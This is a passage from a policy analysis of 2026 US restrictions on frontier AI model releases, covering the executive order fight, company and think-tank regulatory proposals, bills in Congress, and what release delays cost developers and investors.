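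The Economist concluded at the end of June that the system was unsustainable, partly because the government lacked the people to run it. Senior staff were leaving the Office of the National Cyber Director, which led on policy, and the Commerce Department, which carried it out, had few technical experts. Classified tests would do little to show AI companies where the limits lay, because only a handful of their employees had the security clearances needed to find out. Customers were also preparing for more disruption. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said many companies were ready to switch to Chinese open-weight models.

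Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting firm, also warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (30 June 2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. Ball thought the damage to foreign sales had already begun. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he complained that officials had imposed worldwide export controls with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they were afraid the Americans would switch the models off when they got angry, and he thought the June directive had proved them right.

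These warnings are less independent than they look. The Economist took its point about the companies' costs from Ball and also quoted Sacks. All of the warnings date from late June, when the restrictions were tightest. None shows that the White House would repeal the system rather than fix it.

### The order Trump refused to sign

The best documented case of pressure working is from May, when the White House was divided over how far to regulate AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might review AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Officials then drafted an order far milder than Hassett's idea. It let developers choose to give security agencies a model up to 90 days before release, and it already contained the disclaimer about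 mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks attended official briefings that week and at first indicated that he wouldn't oppose the order.

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order the next afternoon. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. In Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), an unnamed official complains that Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed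 it".

Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would amount to licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Semafor reported that the industry's push succeeded because it appealed to officials who already wanted faster AI development, including some in Vance's office and at Hassett's own National Economic Council. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

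The callers may not have needed to do much persuading, since one of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". People in the industry also had practical objections. Some asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software flaws, and whether a company that gave the government a model for 90 days could still share it with allied countries that wanted to test it themselves.

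Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony, twelve days after the cancelled one. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed text and found two notable differences. A minor one was that agencies now had to consult the Commerce Secretary rather than go straight to the head of the department's standards institute. The signed text also cut the government's maximum access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

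On paper, this was a large concession. With a 13-day partner stage like GPT-5.6's, ordinary customers could have waited up to 103 days under the draft, compared with 43 under the signed order. The longer review might also have overwhelmed the testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, so a 90-day review could have left the government with about six to test at once.

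### Shorter delays, but no repeal

BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel, thought that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. Sacks had feared that a future administration would make a voluntary process compulsory, but the current one did something close to that within five weeks of his call to Trump. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued its directive against Anthropic, and on 25 June Altman told his staff in a memo that the government would approve GPT-5.6's customers one by one. The Economist, citing The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval.

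The 30-day limit didn't protect the companies in June, because the directive applied to a model that was already on sale and the request to OpenAI concerned the partner stage, which the limit doesn't cover. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that without an orderly process the White House would improvise in a crisis and overreach. Trump signed the order a week later, but the agencies had until August to build the process, and the White House improvised before it was ready. The limit has probably been more useful since, because a developer that takes part in the framework can plan for a review of at most a month.

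So far, pressure has mostly shortened or softened restrictions rather than removed them. Anthropic added another 150 organisations to Mythos Preview's user list on 2 June, despite the White House's objections in the spring. The government removed the export controls on Fable 5 completely, but the model came back with a stricter safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI testers had checked, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI got its general release of GPT-5.6, but the White House went on to finish its framework in August. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 17 July, even after both models were on sale, Sacks complained about the push for federal agencies to approve models before release and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race".

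To undo the restrictions fully, Trump would have to revoke the order and officials would have to give up their say over who gets a new model first, but neither happened that summer.

It is also unclear how much economic pressure contributed to the reversals in late June. When Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some organisations, he wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", which suggests that officials were satisfied about security. But they were unlikely to admit in writing that they were giving in to investors, so the letter doesn't settle the matter. The published arguments came too late to explain the decision on Mythos 5, since Ball's essay appeared the same day and the Economist's article appeared later.

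There are good reasons to expect the limits to be softened further but not repealed. A developer has less reason to fight them once ordinary customers can buy its model. Trump also hears from people who want tighter control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the May order signed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to require tests and approval for powerful models. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

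The leading developers are not asking for repeal either. According to the Economist, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all accept that some federal regulation is necessary, though only Anthropic wants the government to be able to veto releases. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he also supported clear regulation, but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

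## The case that they will be turned into fixed legal rules

An investor like Pincus can accept regulation if he knows in advance what it requires. The third forecast is that Congress will set those requirements in law. The government would keep its role in the release of frontier models, but the law would specify which models it tests, how long testing may take and where a company can appeal. Officials could no longer improvise as they did in June, and companies would have to give up hope of a return to no federal rules.

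By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for outsiders to test frontier models before public release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. Compulsory federal testing would need a new law, because the June order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

### Why critics of the current process want a law

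OpenAI accepted government testing but objected to how officials handled the preview of GPT-5.6, in which, according to Altman, they approved customers one by one. It did not want that process to become the default. When it announced the preview, OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Six days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework. He said the companies had learned that they needed "a consistent and repeatable approach".

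A developer wants a predictable timetable, assurance that its competitors face the same review, and somewhere to appeal. At present, a company would struggle to show that officials had refused it anything. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model: "No such permission is required or granted." If a law made refusal a formal decision with written reasons, a court could review it.

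The companies have a commercial motive too. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models, and Lehane complains of a "patchwork" that would use up money better spent on safety. Congress can replace state laws with a federal one (preemption), so a company might want a federal law even if it thought federal testing did little for safety.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. On 10 June, the day after releasing Fable 5, it asked for a law that would let the government stop unsafe releases. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued that disclosure and independent testing needed "real enforcement" behind them, eventually including a way to stop or discourage the release of a model that could help cause a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything Washington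 was seriously considering.

Two days later the Commerce Department used something close to that power against Anthropic, but without the safeguards the company had proposed. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its protections on. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and Congress could also require it to sue and let a judge impose the penalty. The June directive gave no detailed reasons, singled out one company and took effect before any court could review it.

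### What each proposal would require

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, would assign testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it more money and freedom to hire. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

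In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out that this rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests giving an overloaded CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. At the release pace Frazier and Rozenshtein described, CAISI would have about two models to test at once even with a 30-day deadline.

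In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the government should block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. The company's detailed framework is looser than that comparison suggests. Developers would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to start bringing in independent evaluators within six months of the law's passage. These evaluators would see unredacted reports and publish their own view of the risks.

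Anthropic's framework sets no waiting period before a release. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. Under OpenAI's plan, the most capable models would wait for CAISI or for the deadline. Ordinary customers might therefore get a new model sooner under Anthropic's plan, but they would also be more likely to lose access to it later.

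Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

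Hassabis's plan attracted support quickly. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box among the plan's supporters. Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The Center for American Progress focuses more on restraining the president than on testing. It accepts that he may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants the government to disclose each restriction, courts to review it and perhaps Congress to be able to overturn it. In its article's hypothetical example of what could go wrong now, officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

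| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic checks | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | A new body, mostly funded by industry, working with federal agencies | Not specified |
| What triggers testing | Capability thresholds still to be set | Computing power used in training, plus the developer's revenue or research spending | Scores on regularly updated benchmarks | Not specified |
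| Who can block a release | Nobody | An agency, possibly only through a court | The new body, once passing its tests is compulsory | The executive branch, temporarily |
| Time limit | A legal deadline, after which the developer may release | No fixed review period | Review starts up to 30 days before release | Restrictions must be temporary; no length given |
| Appeal | Not addressed, since CAISI cannot block | Fast-track review by a court | Not addressed | Courts, and perhaps an override by Congress |
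| State laws | Federal law replaces those on the same frontier risks | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong; even then, only narrow preemption | Not addressed | Not addressed in these demands |

OpenAI's June plan explicitly denies CAISI the power to block a release. Axios therefore overstated the agreement among Amodei, Altman and Hassabis when it reported in July that all three wanted bodies that could limit access to models deemed too dangerous.

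The proposals also differ in how early a developer would know that the rules apply to it. Anthropic's rules would cover a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company can check those numbers before it starts training. But they are a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, and Anthropic concedes that a dangerous model may need less computing power in future. Hassabis's benchmarks would track ability more closely and could let older models drop out of the top class as newer ones improve. But if the body raised its benchmarks during a year of development, a company might not know until near the end whether the rules applied to its model.

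None of the three companies' plans directly addresses the customer lists. OpenAI wants developers to remain free to share models with outside testers during a CAISI review, and Anthropic wants the agency to treat developers equally. Neither proposal would stop officials from asking a company to leave a particular bank or foreign ministry off its list of first customers.

A new testing law would also leave a gap, because it would not by itself repeal the export regulations behind the June directive. Commerce could send another confidential letter even after a model passed its tests. The Center for American Progress would close this gap by applying its proposed limits to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used".

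### The bills in Congress

Hailey Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. The draft covers subjects from workforce training to international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies its rules on frontier models as the most important part for many developers. Khan estimates that the draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks the money would be tightest for hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and for secure computers that can handle classified work.

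Under a bipartisan draft bill, states would give up the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years in exchange for federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's office said the bill would override a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

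The Washington Examiner reports opposition to the draft bargain from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI, a legal think tank, called it a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". It advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Lehane was more positive, finding many of its provisions "worthy of support", which is unsurprising because OpenAI wants both a stronger CAISI and preemption.

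Two later bills, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act, respond more directly to the events of the summer. Cristina Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the House bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. The Center for American Progress describes both bills as early attempts at some of the safeguards it wants. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

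### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

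Oversight is easier for Congress than legislation, because Trump cannot veto a hearing. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Several senators had already written to the administration for details of its unpublished framework, and from January Democratic committee chairs can demand the document. The White House might resist. If it published the framework, companies would get some of the predictability they want without a new law, although the thresholds would probably stay classified.

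A new law is much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which Democrats could reach only with many Republican votes.

Republicans who want to eliminate state AI laws face the same obstacle in the Senate. In an earlier article on preemption, the Center for American Progress noted that an attempt outside the special budget procedure would need 60 votes, and therefore support from both parties. Democrats could therefore offer limits on state laws in return for federal testing, much as Obernolte and Trahan did. Now that Democrats control both chambers, they can ask for narrower preemption than Trahan got in June.

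Trump's position is unclear, since he rejected a voluntary order in May and signed a similar one in June. He might accept a regulator that industry pays for and helps to run. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report from 17 July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop.

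A law that requires testing, audits and incident reports looks more likely than one that lets an agency block a release. OpenAI supports those requirements, and Anthropic has proposed most of them. OpenAI opposes a power to block releases, and Trump has shown little interest in one. The more likely law would turn only part of the 2026 system into fixed rules, and officials could still make informal requests about who gets a model first.

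### Objections to a statute

Amodei himself worries that Congress is too slow. OpenAI released Astra ten weeks after previewing the weaker GPT-5.6, and few bills get through even one committee in that time. LawAI wrote before the midterms that political polarisation had made passing legislation harder than ever, and that talks on preemption would most likely fail.

Even after a law passes, its key terms can remain undefined for years. Khan's example is a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents they must report. Experts agree even less on how to measure whether humans are losing control of an AI system, which both OpenAI and Anthropic want evaluators to assess.

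Supporters of a statute can reply that Congress doesn't have to write the technical details. It could specify who decides, the deadline for deciding and the right to appeal, and let an agency update the thresholds. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Khan adds that an agency changing binding rules must normally publish its plans, take comments and give reasons. That takes time, but it gives companies the warning they didn't get in June.

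States offer a partial way around Congress. If enough of them pass matching laws, Lehane argues, the country will have a national standard in practice. California's law is already in force, and Illinois has added independent checks on what companies disclose. But Lehane says that states should not manage major national security risks, and they have no access to the classified information that some cyber tests need. States could make disclosure and audits legal requirements without settling the federal release process.

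Khan's greater worry is that Congress will cancel state laws before federal testing is ready. Congress can cancel them with a single sentence, but CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests, and in the meantime companies would face neither set of rules. OpenAI proposes replacing state laws only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but a framework can become law long before anyone can carry it out. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could do the testing.

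Rules that the leading companies help write may also suit them. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers and rely partly on data they supply. Khan thinks this would give the developers more lasting influence than the wording of the law, since whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Anthropic also plans to put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals.

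The companies can answer that they know the most about the models and that their plans exempt small firms. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds do exclude nearly every start-up, but one that grows large enough to compete must then pay the full cost of compliance. Khan would let companies contribute expertise but give a public body the final say over published test methods. She also questions the need for private assessors paid by the firms they assess. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the work.

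A statute could also make a temporary control permanent, because repealing it would take Congress, whereas any president can revoke the June order alone. Several of the proposals also allow for stronger controls later. Hassabis says his standards body could "ratchet up" its demands and even coordinate a slowdown in development, and Amodei expects that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps soon.

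The best reply is that the current system has no end date either, and gives companies no clear way to contest a decision. A law could at least limit individual restrictions. Under one of Anthropic's options, an emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would protect a company from an endless ban on one model, but the agency could still impose new bans. None of the four proposals puts an end date on the testing system itself. Congress could add one, as Obernolte and Trahan did for their three-year limit on state laws. It would then have to vote again to keep the controls.

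## What a delayed release costs the companies and their investors

If release delays seriously damaged the AI industry, neither Congress nor President Trump would want to keep them for long. In June, Dean Ball expected such damage within months, because models would be profitable for less time and data centres would be left without foreign customers. We can partly check both parts of his argument against business results since then.

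### How a delay eats into a model's profits

A developer can charge extra for a frontier model only until a rival sells one as good. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models and tracks their prices. A developer that has to delay a release while its rivals carry on therefore loses part of its most profitable period.

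Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a model would earn a premium of $100 million a week for 24 weeks, until a rival matches it. If the government delays the model by six weeks but doesn't delay the rival, the model earns its premium for only 18 weeks. The developer loses $600 million of the $2.4 billion premium, or a quarter. In general, if rivals alone determine when the premium period ends, a delay of d weeks shortens a period of W weeks by a fraction d/W.

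If the government also delays the rival by six weeks, the period still lasts 24 weeks, from week 6 to week 30. The developer gets its money later and may have to borrow in the meantime, but it loses little else.

Suppose instead that the American rival now arrives in week 30, but a foreign developer that Washington can't delay catches up in week 27. The premium then lasts 21 weeks, an eighth less than it would have without the delay.

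| Who has to wait six weeks | Premium period | Length | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 0 to week 24 | 24 weeks | None |
| Only this developer | Week 6 to week 24 | 18 weeks | One quarter |
| This developer and all its rivals | Week 6 to week 30 | 24 weeks | None, but the income comes later |
| All US developers, while a foreign rival catches up in week 27 | Week 6 to week 27 | 21 weeks | One eighth |

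The same six-week delay can thus cost a quarter of the premium or almost nothing, depending on who else has to wait.

The simple fraction counts every week equally, which probably isn't right. If the premium shrinks steadily as rivals get closer, the first weeks are worth the most. If it falls in a straight line to zero over 24 weeks, missing the first six would cost about 44% of the total instead of 25%. But large customers may need weeks to test a new model before they use it much, so the first weeks may bring in less money than in this example.

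### How quickly rivals and cheaper models catch up

The best public data on falling prices comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

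Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of reaching a given score drops 66% a quarter at first, halving about every eight weeks, but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

At the initial rate, the price would fall about 14% during a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's and 30% during a full 30-day government review. If ordinary customers had to wait for both, the price would fall about 40% before they could buy the model.

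These percentages probably overstate what a developer loses. They describe the cheapest way to get a certain benchmark score, and the developer of a new model doesn't have to match that price if its customers want abilities the benchmark doesn't measure. Part of the fall in price also comes from technical improvements that reduce the developer's own costs. Nils Lehr, an economist, commented under the article that AI companies may be selling at a loss, in which case their investors are paying for some of the fall.

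*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to ten-fold a year, which means prices halve every 16 to 22 weeks. It also cites estimates ranging from three-fold to a thousand-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

OpenAI's autumn releases show how quickly a model can lose its advantage. Astra came out on 3 September. Within 26 days, OpenAI had a model that scored one point lower and cost $0.72 per test task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's top model also became cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than its predecessor and scored five points higher.

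But in each of these cases OpenAI undercut itself. It chose when to release the cheaper models and kept any customers who switched to them. These releases show how quickly a model becomes outdated, but not how quickly a rival could have taken OpenAI's business if the government had delayed Astra.

Claude Fable 5 is a better test, because its main competitor was another company and the June directive at first affected only Anthropic. On the coding index in Artificial Analysis' September report, Astra equalled Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. That was 86 days after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic had taken the model offline for 19 of them. On this measure, Anthropic lost at least 22% of the premium period to the directive, and perhaps more, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same and may have done so before Astra.

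The cost of a delay depends heavily on whether customers will switch to a model that is only nearly as good. GPT-5.6 Sol was two points behind Fable 5 on the same index, and it went on general sale on 9 July, 30 days after Fable 5's launch. If that was close enough for customers to switch, Fable 5's premium period lasted 30 days. It was offline for 63% of that time and had only 11 days on sale without a close rival.

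The government ended up delaying both companies. If OpenAI had been free to put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 26 June, Fable 5 would have come back five days after a strong competitor arrived. Instead, the government's request to OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's general sale until 9 July. This gave Anthropic eight days to sell Fable 5 first, which made up for some of the time it had lost to the directive.

The framework completed in August should spread delays more evenly than the government's improvised actions in June, because it is open to every US developer whose model crosses the threshold. Delays will still be uneven, because a developer can decline to take part, officials may need 10 days for one model and 30 for another, and foreign developers don't have to wait.

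### Data centres built for a world market

Ball was also concerned about the money going into data centres. Developers and cloud companies commit to buildings and chips long before they know how much AI they will sell. If the US government stopped foreigners from buying the newest models, those companies would have fewer customers to cover the same costs.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. The commitments equal about ten years of sales at that rate. Anthropic can pay for them only if its sales keep growing, and a permanent loss of foreign customers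 would threaten that growth far more than a delay of a few weeks.

Data centres would still be used under a ban on foreign access to the newest models, because companies could keep selling older ones, as Anthropic did in June. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) points out that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the fastest-growing part of its business, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the directive did not restrict. Anthropic mainly lost the chance to sell its most expensive product, which cost $50 per million tokens written, compared with $25 for Opus. That loss would grow if the restriction lasted, because the older models would gradually fall behind those of unrestricted competitors.

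On 16 June, with both models still offline, the wealth-management arm of the Swiss bank UBS said it did not expect tight restrictions to last. In its main scenario, any damage to the AI sector would probably be marginal unless the restrictions became much broader or lasted longer than markets expected.

UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* also described a scenario that would be bad for share prices. Developers would have less reason to spend on training more capable models if new abilities might bring new restrictions. UBS estimated that training accounts for about half of the demand for AI computing, with the rest coming from customers' use of existing models. To take a made-up figure, if developers cut training by a fifth and customers' use stayed the same, total demand would fall by about a tenth. UBS thought a slowdown in training could weaken investors'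 confidence in chip sales. Chipmakers had accounted for more than half of the rise so far in 2026 in the S&P 500, the main US share index, so losses could spread well beyond the AI developers' own investors.

The bank also said that, over time, restrictions based on nationality could lead foreign researchers to work outside the United States, since the directive had reportedly shut even British- and Canadian-born researchers in America out of frontier work. It said customers might also switch to models from countries without such limits, including China. But investors in older software companies would gain if progress slowed, because those companies would face less pressure from AI tools.

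UBS advises investors, and the same note recommended that its clients keep money in AI shares, advice that a calm main scenario suited. Still, UBS said what would change its mind, and the restrictions it discussed ended within about two weeks.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the same risk by comparing its forecasts for Anthropic from before the directive with those it made on 18 June. It still expected annualised sales of $93 billion in May 2027. Its central estimate of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing rose slightly, to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX's shares had sold well. But the directive lowered its pessimistic estimate from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, this estimate rose to about $720 billion, recovering three-quarters of the loss. FutureSearch thought some of the damage would remain because investors now knew the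 government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

Forecasts of this kind can also weaken the pressure on the government. If investors expect a restriction to end soon, they don't sell their shares or cancel data centres. Officials then see little harm and have less reason to lift the restriction. Economic pressure could force a reversal only if investors first believed that the restriction might last.

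### What happened to sales and spending after June

Anthropic's sales show no obvious damage. In early June, before the directive, the company told investors that its annualised sales would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Sacra estimates that annualised sales reached $65 billion in July, even though Fable 5 had just spent 19 days offline.

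The quarterly figures are harder to interpret. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. The government directive that shut off the company's best model fell almost entirely in the second quarter. Taken at face value, these figures show revenue growing three times as fast in that quarter as in the next, when customers could buy the model.

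That comparison doesn't rule out harm from the directive, because Anthropic was growing so fast that it could have lost many sales in June and still had an excellent quarter. Some of the harm could also have come later, if customers who lost access in June signed smaller contracts over the summer. But Mowshowitz has other explanations for the slower third quarter: customers disliked several Opus models, some worried about data retention with Fable, and Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer.

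Anthropic could plainly survive a 19-day restriction. It was taking in about $180 million a day, an annual rate of $65 billion. The direct loss from 19 days without any sales would have been roughly $3.4 billion, less than 3% of the cash it had in the autumn. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because only two of its models were offline.

OpenAI is less able than Anthropic to absorb a loss. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which attributes the growth to demand for its newer models and business products. But its losses also widened, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that it remains far from profitable. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.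 A restriction that frightens investors is a greater risk to a company that depends on new investment, even if the lost sales are small.

OpenAI's sales don't follow the restrictions either. They grew quickly in the third quarter, which began with GPT-5.6 still limited to approved partners, and levelled off in October and November, when ordinary customers could buy Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had not changed in two months and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Competition, prices and the quality of new models seem to affect a developer's sales more than a 13-day wait does.

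Spending on computing also kept growing. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 20% on the previous quarter and 103% on a year earlier. Data centres accounted for about 93% of it. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a rise of 12%, but the quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would rise only about 4%.

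Nvidia's sales are a late signal of demand, because its customers may have ordered many of the chips before June. Its commitments to buy from its own suppliers are a better guide to what it expects. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US financial regulator. Nvidia probably wouldn't have raised them by 40% if it feared a long slump in demand. Its forecast also assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips in China, so it expects to grow even without one of the world's largest markets, but this doesn't show how it would do if American developers could sell their best models only at home.

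The developers' spending is further evidence of this. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and is increasing this spending about four-fold a year. OpenAI's is growing about three-fold a year. Investors were also still willing to buy Anthropic's shares. Its IPO filing named its conflict with the Trump administration as a risk, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), but the company priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had predicted in June. Sacra lists Anthropic's value as $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in the funding round just before the directive.

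This is good evidence that the industry could bear restrictions lasting two or three weeks, but it is weak evidence about longer ones, because the government lifted the June restrictions before companies had to change their plans. Nobody knows how many foreign customers would have cancelled contracts after six months, or whether lenders would still have financed new data centres.

The brief restrictions may also have left a cost that quarterly results don't show. On 28 June the technology analyst Evans (2026) asked how anyone could build a company around a model "that could be turned off tomorrow". A customer that shares this concern may keep buying from Anthropic but also pay for a second supplier, and refuse to let its products depend on either. Anthropic would then be less able to raise prices for years to come, even if the government never repeated the directive.

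Future delays may also cost more than those of 2026. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, a frontier model trained two years from now will cost about 12 times as much as one trained today, and its developer may have no more time than developers have now to earn the money back before rivals catch up. A 30-day review would then put far more money at risk, unless sales had grown as fast as training costs.

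## Whether Chinese and open-weight models make the restrictions pointless

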